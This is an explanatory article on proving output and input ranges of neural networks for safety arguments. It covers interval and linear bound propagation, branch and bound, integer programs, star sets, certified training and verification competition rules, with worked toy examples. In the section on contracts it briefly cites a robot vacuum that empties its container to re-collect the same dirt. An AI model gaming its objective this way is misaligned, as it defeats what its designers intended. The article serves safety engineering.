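# Proving Input and Output Ranges of Neural Networks for Use in System Safety Arguments

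## Learned components, range guarantees and contracts

Output range analysis is a branch of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a computer system against a stated requirement. It deals with neural networks, which are functions whose numerical settings come from training on examples instead of from a programmer. Given a network and a set of possible inputs, the analysis produces limits that the output cannot cross on any of those inputs. Engineers can use these limits to argue that a larger system, such as a robot arm or a car, is safe when it contains a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training instead of from rules that someone wrote.

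A network's output matters mainly for its physical effects, such as whether a robot arm hits somebody. A safety argument therefore has to combine a proof about the network with facts about sensors, motors and surroundings, and the proof's usefulness depends on exactly what it proves. Showing that an output stays within limits is usually much easier than showing that it is correct, and many safety arguments that need correctness have only the limits.

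### The network and the range problem

A feedforward neural network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction, without loops. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function, the activation function, to the result. Training adjusts the weights and biases. The activation function that verification tools most often handle is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit:

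ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. In the terms of *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a neuron is activated when its incoming sum is not negative. Writing W for a layer's table of weights and b for its biases, a network with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) computes

h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), f(x) = W₃h₂ + b₃

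and deeper networks repeat the middle step. Here is one small enough to trace by hand, with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

For inputs between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs zero and the network outputs x. Above 1, both neurons are active, their slopes cancel, and the network's output stays at 1. So for inputs from 0 to 3, the output range is exactly the interval from 0 to 1.

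The range problem is to find that interval when the network is too big to trace. *A simple algorithm for output range analysis for deep neural networks* (2024) states it formally: given a trained network f and linear constraints that define a set X of inputs, find an interval that contains f(x) for every x in X. The paper then restricts X to a box, with one interval per input variable. Read literally, the definition accepts "between minus a billion and a billion" as an answer for the toy network above, so the difficulty is in finding a tight interval.

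Sampling many inputs and recording the smallest and largest outputs can underestimate a network's output range, because the worst input may lie between two samples. Searching downhill for the minimum is also unsafe, because the search can stop at one of the output surface's many local minima. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns and can be a different linear function under each. Goubault, Palumby and colleagues (2021), in *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra*, warn that the number of patterns can be quite large even for small networks. They study how to find the output range because checks of a network's robustness, its compliance with a specification, and its behaviour inside a feedback system all depend on it.

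The phrase "input range" has two meanings. It can mean the *input set*, the inputs for which somebody claims the guarantee, chosen before the analysis starts. It can also mean the *preimage* of some outputs, the inputs that lead to them, which an analyst finds by working backwards. In the toy network, the input set was 0 to 3. The preimage of "0.5 or more" is every x from 0.5 upwards, including values beyond 3, which the guarantee does not cover. Proving that the output never exceeds 1 on the input set X is the same as proving that the preimage of "more than 1" contains no inputs in X.

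### Sound, complete, or merely too wide

A shopping bill can illustrate the vocabulary of proof methods. In *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Urban adds up four prices, €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35, each rounded up to a whole euro. The rounded total is €16, and the true total is €14.20. "At most €16" is an *over-approximation* because it includes every total the bill could really have, plus some it could not.

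Suppose the shopper has €20. Rounding up proves that this is enough, because the true total cannot be more than €16. With only €15, the same method raises a false alarm, because it cannot prove that the money is enough, although it is. The method is still *sound*, meaning it never declares a false property proved. Rounding down would be unsound, because it gives €12 and would wrongly prove that €13 is enough. Rounding up is not *complete*, however. A complete method, given enough time, decides every question in its class, as adding the prices to the cent does.

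The simplest way to bound a network's output is to bound each neuron separately, which can overestimate the range. For inputs from 0 to 3, the toy network's first neuron lies between 0 and 3 and its second between 0 and 2, so their difference lies between −2 and 3. This interval is correct but far too wide. An output of −2, for example, would require the first neuron to be at its minimum and the second at its maximum, which no single x can produce. The method can prove that the output never exceeds 5, but not that it never exceeds 2, though both are true. So when a sound but incomplete method fails to prove a property, the property may be false, or the interval may just be too loose.

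Complete methods take longer to run. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) reports that earlier approaches turned the range problem into satisfiability and optimisation problems that are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all of them quickly, and that the difficulty grows with the number of neurons. The paper instead replaces the network with a smaller one whose weights are intervals, which makes the analysis faster but less precise. *pyNeVer* (Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella) divides existing tools in roughly the same way, into those that give deterministic guarantees and those that compute sound approximations.

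### Contracts

A guarantee about one component is useful to the people who build the others only if it comes with its conditions. A *contract* states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock (2024) give a simple example. A network in a robot receives one input, a voltage between 0 and 1 V from a sensor that measures the slope of the floor, and outputs a voltage for the motor, which accepts 0 to 6 V. A contract for the network might assume that the sensor voltage is between 0 and 1 V and guarantee that the motor voltage is between 0 and 6 V.

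The motor supplier can now ignore the network's weights, and the sensor supplier knows what to show about the sensor. If the sensor breaks and delivers 1.4 V, the network's guarantee has not been violated, but it is of no use because it does not cover that input.

Theorems about whole systems have the same form. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, write it as: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. They point out that a system with a valid proof can still go wrong if φ is false in the real world, as with the broken sensor, or if ψ is the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt repeatedly. No proof tool will catch that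 mistake, because it takes ψ as given.

### A bound on size and a bound on error

A thermometer's data sheet might promise that it reads between −50 and 60 degrees. It might also promise that the reading is within 1 degree of the truth. With f(x) for the reading and t for the actual temperature, the promises are

−50 ≤ f(x) ≤ 60 for every x in X

|f(x) − t| ≤ 1 for every x in X

A *range guarantee* states that a component's output stays within fixed limits, while an *accuracy guarantee* states that the output is close to the true value. A thermometer stuck at 20 always meets a range guarantee whose limits include 20, even when its reading is wrong.

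The range guarantee limits the error only loosely. If the real temperature also lies between −50 and 60, the reading can be wrong by at most 110 degrees. An accuracy guarantee implies a range guarantee when the real temperature is bounded. For example, a thermometer accurate to 1 degree, in a place where the temperature stays between −49 and 59, must read between −50 and 60. Which guarantee matters depends on the argument that uses it. A range is enough to show that the reading will fit on a display, but someone storing vaccines also needs a tighter limit on the error.

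Accuracy is harder to prove than range. A range guarantee involves only f and X, which a proof tool has as exact mathematical objects, but an accuracy guarantee also involves t, which is not in the network and depends on the world. When t is given by a formula, however, range analysis can prove accuracy too. In the motor example of Attala and colleagues, the correct voltage is 5 times the sensor voltage. A network that outputs 3 V whatever the slope satisfies the range contract but is useless, with an error of 3 V at one end of the scale and 2 V at the other. An engineer can instead analyse the range of f(x) − 5x, and a proof that this difference stays between −0.1 and 0.1 is an accuracy guarantee.

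However, people mostly train networks for tasks where no such formula exists. Nobody can write down the function from camera pixels to "there is a pedestrian ahead" and subtract it from the network's output. The exception is a surrogate, a network that replaces a calculation engineers already have but find too slow or too large, like the braking-distance networks in Urban's title. A surrogate's output can be compared with the original calculation. A range alone would give little assurance here, because an estimate can be a plausible length and still be shorter than the distance the aircraft needs.

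### How the idea developed

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published an early method for proving output bounds in 2010. They defined a safe network as one whose output always falls within specified bounds, and tested the method on a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip from six joint angles. All its training examples came from a region where the arm could move safely, which made safe outputs likely but did not guarantee them. Their program checks an abstract network that over-approximates the real one, so if the abstract network is safe, the real one is too. If the check finds an input that produces an unsafe output, the program tries that input on the real network. If the real network's output is safe, the program refines the abstraction and checks again. The later *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* uses a similar loop to shrink networks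 that are too large for a verification tool to handle directly.

decomposition.al's *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) is a sympathetic reading of the 2010 paper with some sharp complaints. The network had three hidden neurons and 141 training examples, tiny even then. The tip's position follows from the joint angles by ordinary geometry, so the task did not need learning at all. And the property itself seemed dull: if outputs must stay in a range, add a step that clamps them to it.

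The last complaint is right about the simplest case, because a clamp guarantees the range of any network, trained or not. But when the clamp acts, it replaces the network's output with a limit value that may be just as wrong, so it does not improve accuracy. A proof shows that the clamp would never have to act on the stated inputs. A proof is also more useful when the required range depends on the input. For example, "Brake at 80 per cent or more whenever the obstacle is closer than 10 metres" is a range guarantee on part of the input space, and a clamp with constant limits cannot provide it without also braking hard on an empty road. Pulina and Tacchella seem to have taken this objection seriously. Their 2011 follow-up considers "local safety", which, on decomposition.al's admittedly quick reading, requires that an input close to a training example produce an output close to that example's.

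By 2017, researchers were analyzing larger networks. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* reports using its tool, Sherlock, on networks with up to 1,500 neurons, including controllers and image classifiers.

The argument for combining such proofs came from researchers concerned with much larger systems. In a research agenda that first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015 and accompanied an open letter with over 8,000 signatures, Russell and colleagues cite the 2010 paper and call for a "componentized architecture", in which guarantees about parts combine, according to how the parts connect, into properties of the whole. They had in mind agents made of separate modules, such as a predictive model, an estimate of the current state and a policy for choosing actions. They acknowledged that the field lacked a formal "algebra" for defining and comparing such designs, and that an AI system,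 unlike ordinary software on a known machine, works in surroundings its designer only partly knows. A longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, adds that formal verification might be the best method in the long run but still be too expensive for the teams closest to building superintelligence when they need it, in which case good engineering standards could matter more.

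The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), Richard Mallah's map of the field for a 2017 conference, includes a short entry on verifying machine learning components. The entry suggests that each type of learning algorithm may need separate treatment and cites Pulina and Tacchella among the existing work. It also mentions simplified summaries of the distributions that learning algorithms produce, which might make simple deductive proofs possible. It does not name output ranges or the convergence of learning as things to prove. Mallah does note that a proof about a trained model does not cover what the model becomes as it continues to learn from new data, a problem that the 2010 work did not need to address and that he calls underexplored. Elsewhere, the document recommends machine learning "with contracts", as in software design, because contracts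 let people verify a system piece by piece.

### What an argument can draw on

A proof about a network is a different result from a proof about the machine it controls, even when one uses the other. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via dL* (2024) separates the two by checking "open-loop" queries on the network alone, then using the results in a proof that the controlled system stays safe for unlimited time. Other evidence is not proof. The example of the robot with the slope sensor shows how the questions differ.

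| Kind of evidence | What it answers about the robot |
|---|---|
| Proof about a fixed network | Can these weights ever produce more than 6 V from a sensor voltage between 0 and 1 V? |
| Measured performance of verification tools | Will a tool finish that proof for a network of this size, and how often do such tools get the answer wrong? |
| Proof about a learning algorithm | If the weights keep changing in use, do they settle, and do they stay bounded? |
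| Proof about the whole system | Does the robot stay below its speed limit on every permitted slope, for as long as it runs? |
| Statistical evidence | On floors like those in the test data, how often is the voltage off by more than 0.1 V? |
| Runtime monitoring | Is the sensor voltage between 0 and 1 V at this moment, and what takes over if it is not? |
| Results on the limits of proof | Which of these questions can no method settle, or none at a bearable cost? |

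## Proofs about a fixed network: how the bounds are computed

One small network is enough to show how most range proofs work. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the surrounding system needs y ≤ 2.5. The largest value y can reach is 2, so the requirement holds, but not every method can prove it.

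Interval arithmetic bounds each step separately. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron outputs something between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. That is too wide. A better method replaces each ReLU with a straight line that never falls below it. For a sum z between −2 and 2, the line z/2 + 1 will do, and adding the lines for the two neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

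The range is now 0 to 3, which is still too wide. The remaining option is to go through the signs of the two sums case by case, because y has a simple formula in each case:

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | y | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2x₁ | 2 |
| positive | negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| negative | positive | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

The range is exactly 0 to 2. Of the three calculations, only the last proves y ≤ 2.5, but it also takes the most computation because the number of cases can double with every neuron.

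As with the earlier one-input network, interval arithmetic loses precision here by combining extremes that no single input produces. h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1, but interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the neurons share their inputs. In a plot of one sum against the other, the reachable points form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The intervals cover the whole square around that diamond, and the bound of 4 comes from the square's corner at (2, 2), which no input reaches.

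### Interval propagation

Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, give the general rule for intervals. For a layer that computes z = Wx + b, split the weight table W into W⁺, which keeps the positive weights and has zeros elsewhere, and W⁻, which does the same for the negative ones. Then

lowest z = W⁺ · (lowest x) + W⁻ · (highest x) + b

highest z = W⁺ · (highest x) + W⁻ · (lowest x) + b

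A negative weight swaps the ends of an input's interval, because a larger input makes the sum smaller. The procedure then applies ReLU to both ends of the sum's interval. The resulting intervals are the inputs to the next layer, and this repeats until the output.

This takes little more computation than running the network a few times. But each layer starts from the previous layer's box, including corners that no input can reach, so the bounds tend to get looser with depth.

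The loss is especially serious for an accuracy guarantee. In the robot with the slope sensor, the correct motor voltage is 5x for a sensor voltage x between 0 and 1. A perfect network would always output exactly 5x. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range, 0 to 5, for both the network's output and the correct voltage. But subtracting one range from the other only bounds the error between −5 and 5, which is too wide to be useful. Proving that the error is small requires a method that keeps track of how both voltages depend on x until it subtracts them.

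### Linear bounds and back-substitution

CROWN and DeepPoly are two names for an analysis that does this. They bound the output by linear formulas in the network's inputs and insert numbers only at the end. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe how their tool carries it out:

1. Interval propagation gives each neuron's sum z a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes everything through. If u is at most 0, it always outputs zero. Such neurons are *stable* and need no approximation.
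2. An unstable neuron, with l below zero and u above it, gets a line on each side: αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α is any number from 0 to 1.
3. Starting at the output, the tool replaces each neuron with one of its lines, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. For an upper bound on the output, a neuron with a positive coefficient gets its upper line and one with a negative coefficient gets its lower line.
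4. The tool inserts the input limits into the final formula.

Before the final pass, the tool usually runs the same backward calculation from the hidden layers, because tighter values of l and u give tighter lines.

The upper line is fixed once l and u are known, but the slope α of the lower line is free, and it can matter a lot. The one-input network from the previous section, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) with x from 0 to 3, shows this. Interval arithmetic gave it a range of −2 to 3. Its first neuron is stable and outputs x. The other is unstable and has a negative coefficient, so the upper bound is

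f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 1)

The upper bound is 3 with α = 0, 2 with α = ½, and 1 with α = 1, which is the true maximum. The lower bound is x/3, so the method finds the exact range, 0 to 1. The α-CROWN variant adjusts the slopes by gradient descent, a step-by-step search for better values. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early can make the bound looser but not invalid.

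Adjusting the slopes does not improve the upper bound on the two-input network. Both neurons have positive coefficients, so the bound uses only the fixed upper lines and stays at 3.

LeCates and Wu's tool also treats the requirement as an extra final layer. To show that output A never exceeds output B, it bounds A − B as one quantity, so terms common to both outputs can cancel. The same cancellation gives a useful error bound for the motor network, because the linear bounds still contain x when the tool subtracts 5x.

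LeCates and Wu point out that their tool and the other leading ones use floating-point arithmetic, so all of these bounds are sound only up to rounding error.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, tools usually turn to *branch and bound*, which splits the problem, bounds each part, and splits any unproved part again. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two ways to split. A tool can cut the input set into smaller pieces, or it can treat the "on" and "off" states of an unstable neuron as separate problems. The procedure ends when it has proved every part or found an actual input that violates the requirement.

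On the two-input network, a split on h₁ goes as follows.

- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is zero and y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2. This half is finished.
- If x₁ + x₂ is positive, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂, and y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3. This half needs another split, on h₂, which gives y = 2x₁ or y = x₁ + x₂. Both are at most 2.

The proof needs three finished cases instead of four. In a large network, the method can eliminate far more cases, because a case that is finished early doesn't have to be subdivided further.

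Cutting the input box works here too. The half with x₁ below zero gives y ≤ 4/3. The other half gives a bound of 8/3, which is too high, but halving it again gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4. If the requirement were y ≤ 2, however, repeated cutting would bring the bound closer to 2 without ever reaching it, because the line where h₂ switches on and off runs into the corner (1, 1), where y is exactly 2, and some box always straddles that line. Splitting on the neuron removes the approximation. Input splitting suits networks with a handful of inputs, such as controllers, while image networks, with hundreds or thousands of pixels, usually need splits on neurons.

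A split on a neuron adds a fact, for example that x₁ + x₂ is positive, which plain linear bound propagation does not use. Take the case in which both neurons are on and y = 2x₁. For a lower bound, the box alone allows x₁ = −1 and gives −2, even though x₁ cannot be negative when both sums are positive. β-CROWN, a later version of the method, builds the facts into the formula. It subtracts each sum, multiplied by some number β that is not negative:

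2x₁ ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂)

The inequality holds because the subtracted terms are never negative in this case. With both β's equal to 1, the right-hand side is 0, so y cannot be negative. As with the slopes, any permitted β gives a valid bound. *Closing the Loop* explains that the tool optimises the α's and β's together.

### Getting by with fewer splits

Much of the progress in 2025 and 2026 came from reducing the number of cases.

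One way is to choose the splits better. A poor choice near the start duplicates work in every case below it, yet many tools pick the next neuron with a quick score. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that shortlists 10 or 15 neurons, simulates a split on each followed by a further split, recomputes the bounds and compares the results. In Marabou, an established verification tool, the score is ab/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of other neurons that each half of the split fixes as on or off. Five in each half scores about 2.3, while nine in one and one in the other scores about 0.8. The uneven split scores lower because the half that fixes only one neuron would still be nearly as hard as the original problem.

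Simulation takes time, so the program does it only near the top of the search. Simulation raised Marabou's running time on one easy problem from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, but cut it on a hard one from 538 seconds to 66. With a limit of half an hour per problem, Marabou solved 47 of the 235 problems in one benchmark with simulation and 30 without it. The gain depends on the settings, since several other configurations solved only 36. α,β-CROWN, a tool that runs on graphics processors, gained less. It already used one-step lookahead, and the deeper version solved two more problems and cut the time by 15 to 24 per cent on problems that needed branch and bound.

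Another way is to throw out inputs that already have a proof. The bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 is too weak for the whole box, but it does prove y ≤ 2.5 wherever x₁ is at most 0.5. Only inputs with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 are still in doubt. On that smaller box both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4, and

y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

This proves the requirement without splitting anything. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) adds such clipping to α,β-CROWN in two forms. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box, as above, and updates all the bounds from it. Complete clipping keeps the exact linear constraint and uses it to tighten the bounds of individual neurons, which is more precise but takes more computation. Obtaining the constraints takes almost no extra computation, because bound propagation has already produced them.

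On lsnc, a benchmark of neural controllers, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems from 142.3 million to 5.3 million, but the running time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On another benchmark, nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but took 2,846 seconds, compared with 1,581 without clipping and 1,194 with relaxed clipping. The number of subproblems is therefore a poor predictor of running time. The clearest gain was on a larger controller for a simulated quadrotor. The tool finished in about 29 hours with complete clipping, but ran out of time after three days with relaxed clipping or no clipping.

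A third approach tightens the lines themselves by bounding several neurons together. In the two-input network, h₁ can exceed half its sum by at most 1, and so can h₂. Adding these separate limits gives the familiar x₁ + 2. But h₁ exceeds half its sum by 1 only when that sum is 2 or −2, and then the other sum is zero and h₂ contributes no excess. Jointly the excess is never more than 1, so

y ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2

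This is the exact maximum from a single linear bound. Finding joint bounds for every group of neurons in a large network takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, find them for only two or three neurons at a time. They choose these neurons with a score adapted from those that tools use to choose neurons for splitting. For each joint bound, their program goes through the on/off combinations of the chosen neurons and keeps the loosest limit, so the bound holds for every combination.

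They tested it on 344 questions about small networks, most of them about whether a slight change to an image of a handwritten digit could shift the network's output by more than a set amount. With just under four hours per question, Marabou answered 301, compared with 202 when it used DeepPoly alone. When it computed joint bounds for nearly all the neurons, it answered only 94, because it spent too long on unnecessary bounds. Even the selective version slowed Marabou down on many of the easier questions.

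### Integer programs and Sherlock

A *mixed-integer program* is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can describe a ReLU exactly. The encoding in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* gives each neuron a variable t, which is 0 when the neuron is on and 1 when it is off, and uses a constant M at least as large as any value that can occur. For a neuron with sum z and output h, the constraints are

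h ≥ z

h ≤ z + M·t

h ≥ 0

h ≤ M·(1 − t)

If t = 0, the top two lines force h to equal z. If t = 1, the bottom two force h to be zero, and the top line then holds only if z is zero or negative.

For the two-input network, M = 2 is large enough. A solver searches for an input that satisfies the network's constraints and the added constraint h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5. None of the four combinations of t₁ and t₂ allows such an input, which proves that y stays below 2.5.

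If the solver lets t take fractional values, adding the encoding's second and fourth constraints gives 2h ≤ z + 2, or h ≤ z/2 + 1, which is the upper line from the start of this section. Solvers use such relaxations to discard combinations without trying them, so integer programming is also a form of branch and bound. M should be small because with M = 1,000 the same step gives only h ≤ z/2 + 500, which discards almost nothing. The paper suggests estimating M from the weights and the limits on the inputs.

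A single integer program could find the maximum directly, but this is often slow. Sherlock, the paper's tool, does as much as possible by cheaper means:

1. Pick an input from the permitted set and compute the network's output there.
2. Improve it by local search. Around any input there is a region in which the same neurons stay on, and within it the network is linear, so an ordinary linear program finds the best point. Repeat from there until the output stops rising.
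3. Ask the integer program whether any permitted input gives an output higher by at least δ, a small tolerance.
4. If so, continue the local search from that input. If not, report the current value plus δ as the upper bound.

Starting at (0.2, 0.5), where h₁ is on and h₂ is off, one linear program moves to (1, 1) and finds y = 2. With δ = 0.001, the tool then searches for an input with y of at least 2.001, finds none, and reports 2.001 as the upper bound. If the search starts at (−0.6, −0.2), both neurons are off and y is constant at zero around that point, so local search cannot find a direction that increases y. The integer program must find an input with a higher output before local search can continue.

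Each round raises the estimate by at least δ, and the output has a maximum, so the rounds must end. They end only when the integer program has ruled out any output above the reported bound. That bound is therefore never below the true maximum and at most δ above it.

For a controller with three inputs and 500 hidden neurons, Sherlock bounded the control signal between −2.68772 and 3.00263. In another test, the researchers allowed changes to a block of 50 pixels in an image of a handwritten 5. The network's score for "5" could not fall below 9.62, and no other digit's score could rise above 5.71, so none of those changes could alter the network's answer. Bounding each of the ten scores separately was enough here, but if the range for "5" had overlapped another digit's, the proof would have had to bound the differences between scores.

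Size alone does not predict how hard a network is to bound. Sherlock bounded a trained network with two inputs and 1,500 neurons in under ten minutes. But it solved none of 100 randomly generated networks within 20 minutes each, though these had only ten inputs and 250 neurons, with half of their weights nonzero.

Without step 3, Sherlock would produce an estimate, not a proof. *A simple algorithm for output range analysis for deep neural networks* produces such an estimate using simulated annealing, which moves randomly around the input box and sometimes accepts a worse point to avoid getting stuck. The method doesn't need the network's weights, and the paper argues that it converges to the true extremes in the long run. But after any finite run, its answer may still be too low, as with ordinary sampling.

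### Star sets

Instead of limits on each neuron, a tool can keep a description of the whole set of values that a layer can produce. NNV, one of the earlier tools that *A simple algorithm for output range analysis for deep neural networks* reviews, offers several kinds of description, including *star sets*. A star set consists of a centre c, some direction vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and linear constraints on how far to go in each direction:

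all points c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ for which the numbers a₁, …, aₘ satisfy the constraints

A layer's weights and biases transform the star's centre and directions but do not change its constraints, so this step is exact. For the two-input network, a₁ and a₂ are x₁ and x₂, and applying the weights turns the star into the diamond that interval arithmetic replaced with a square.

The ReLU step can be exact or approximate. The exact version cuts the star in two wherever a neuron is unstable, keeps one part as it is and sets that neuron's value to zero in the other. This gives the range 0 to 2, but the number of stars can double with each unstable neuron, as with any case split. The approximate version keeps a single star and adds a new variable h for the neuron's output, with the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line. This gives 0 to 3. Unlike back-substitution, which uses only one lower line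 per neuron, the star keeps both lower constraints, and a linear program finds the best combination, which takes longer.

### Lipschitz bounds

All these methods work through the network neuron by neuron. A *Lipschitz constant* summarises the whole network in a single number L, which limits how fast the output can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

If we measure the distance between two inputs by their largest difference in any one coordinate, the two-input network has L = 2, because its steepest formula is 2x₁. Since y is 0 at the centre of the box and every input is within 1 of the centre, y is at most 2.

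That is as good as the case split, but finding the best L requires going through the same on/off patterns. It takes less computation to estimate L by multiplying together the largest amplification of each layer. The hidden layer and the output layer can each double a change, which gives L = 4 and only y ≤ 4. Like interval arithmetic, this estimate is loose because it assumes that the worst cases of both layers happen at once.

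A Lipschitz constant also makes it possible to prove a bound from samples. If we cut the box into a 10-by-10 grid of squares and run the network at the centre of each, every input is within 0.1 of a sample. The highest sampled output is 1.8, so even the easily computed constant of 4 proves y ≤ 1.8 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.2. The same method could bound the network's error using correct answers only at the samples, provided the true quantity also has a known maximum rate of change. Someone would have to justify that rate from the physics. The number of samples also grows very quickly with the number of inputs, and the same grid with ten inputs would need 10 billion.

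### Working backwards from the output

It is sometimes useful to know which inputs lead to a given output. Suppose the system must avoid outputs above 1.5. The joint bound y ≤ x₁ + 1 shows that y can exceed 1.5 only if x₁ is above 0.5. This region is an over-approximation of the preimage. If sensors or another component guarantee that x₁ stays below 0.5, the proof is complete. The looser bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 would show only that x₁ must be above −0.5, so tight bounds matter just as much here as they do when bounding outputs.

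A lower bound on the output gives an under-approximation, a region that lies entirely inside the preimage but may leave some of its inputs out. A ReLU never outputs less than its input sum, so y ≥ 2x₁, and every input with x₁ above 0.75 produces an output above 1.5. The exact preimage covers 14 per cent of the input box, while the over-approximation covers 25 per cent and the under-approximation 12.5 per cent. Proving that a dangerous output cannot happen requires the over-approximation. The under-approximation is useful when the output is desired, such as "brake", and an engineer wants to know which inputs are certain to produce it.

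General preimage methods do this with many linear bounds at once. Each bound cuts the input box along a flat boundary, and together the cuts enclose a region. If this region is too crude an approximation, the method splits the box or some neurons and repeats the calculation on each part. INVPROP, one such method, also uses the condition on the output to tighten the bounds inside the network, since those bounds need to hold only for inputs that lead to the outputs in question. Shmuel and Katz generalise INVPROP to compute their joint bounds. Clipping is also a preimage calculation, applied to the outputs that would violate the requirement.

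### Smaller networks with interval weights

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal build their smaller network by merging groups of neurons within a layer. Each merged neuron gets weight intervals wide enough to cover the originals.

When neurons are merged, their outgoing weight must be multiplied by the number of neurons merged, or the abstraction can be unsound. For example, h₁ and h₂ both have weight 1 on x₁, and their weights on x₂ are 1 and −1, so the merged neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + w·x₂), where w can be anything from −1 to 1. Both connect to the output with weight 1. If the merged neuron also has weight 1, the smaller network outputs 1 for the input (1, 0), while the real network outputs 2, because the merged neuron replaces two neurons but is counted only once. If two neurons connect to the next merged group with weights of 7, 8, 10 and 11, the range from 7 to 11 is doubled, and the combined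 weight is the interval from 14 to 22. The proof that this covers the original network treats the merged neuron's value as the average of the originals, since an average multiplied by their number gives their sum.

With the correct weight of 2, the two-input example has a bound of 0 to 4, no better than plain intervals, because the merged neurons respond to x₂ in opposite ways. In the paper's experiments on an aircraft collision-avoidance network, the choice of neurons to merge changed the range noticeably, even with the total held constant. The researchers leave open how best to choose them.

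### Training networks that are easier to bound

Rather than wait for better proof methods, engineers can train the network so that a simple method works. This is *certified training*. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on the training examples. Certified training also reduces an upper bound on the error over a small box around each example:

loss = (1 − κ) · (error at the example) + κ · (upper bound on the error in the box)

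The bound often comes from interval propagation, which is fast enough to repeat at every training step and works with gradient descent. The number κ sets the balance, and training usually starts with a small value and raises it gradually.

This training produces a network with fewer unstable neurons and less cancellation between them, so bounds that take little compute lie close to the true range. Suppose the two-input network were trained this way, with heavy emphasis on the bound. Its bounds are loose because of the opposite weights on x₂, and training could remove the looseness by setting those weights to zero. The network would become 2·ReLU(x₁), and interval arithmetic would find its exact range, 0 to 2. But the new network would ignore x₂, so at the input (0, 1) it would output 0 instead of the original network's 1.

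If the original output was right, the new network has a better range proof and is wrong by 1. Real training usually results in a milder compromise, but the same conflict remains because the functions that are easiest to bound are not always the ones that fit the data. The certified term also assumes that the correct answer at the example remains correct throughout the box. This assumption is usually safe for a slightly altered picture of a pedestrian, but it may be false for a sensor reading close to a braking threshold. A bound on the error in the box would then measure the distance to the wrong answer.

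## How well verification tools perform in controlled comparisons

Most of the speed-ups in the previous section were measured in tests that a method's own developers designed and ran. Since 2020, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has given different teams' tools the same problems each year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results of the July 2026 edition, in which eleven teams entered 13 tools. The best tool solved 94 per cent of the problems in the main track, but the problems vary so much that this figure is a poor guide to how well the tool will do on any particular network.

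### Rules and scoring

Each problem, or *instance*, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can report that the property holds for every permitted input, or that it fails. If it reports a failure, it must supply a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property. It can also stop without a result. All networks use the ONNX file format, and all properties use VNN-LIB. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Teams choose between machines with more processor cores and machines with a graphics card, and ten of the 13 tools used a graphics card.

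A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing is worthwhile only if the guess is more than 93.75 per cent likely to be right. Finishing before the time limit earns no extra points. Instances are grouped into benchmarks, which count equally towards the final score. On each benchmark, the best tool gets 100 and the others get a proportional score.

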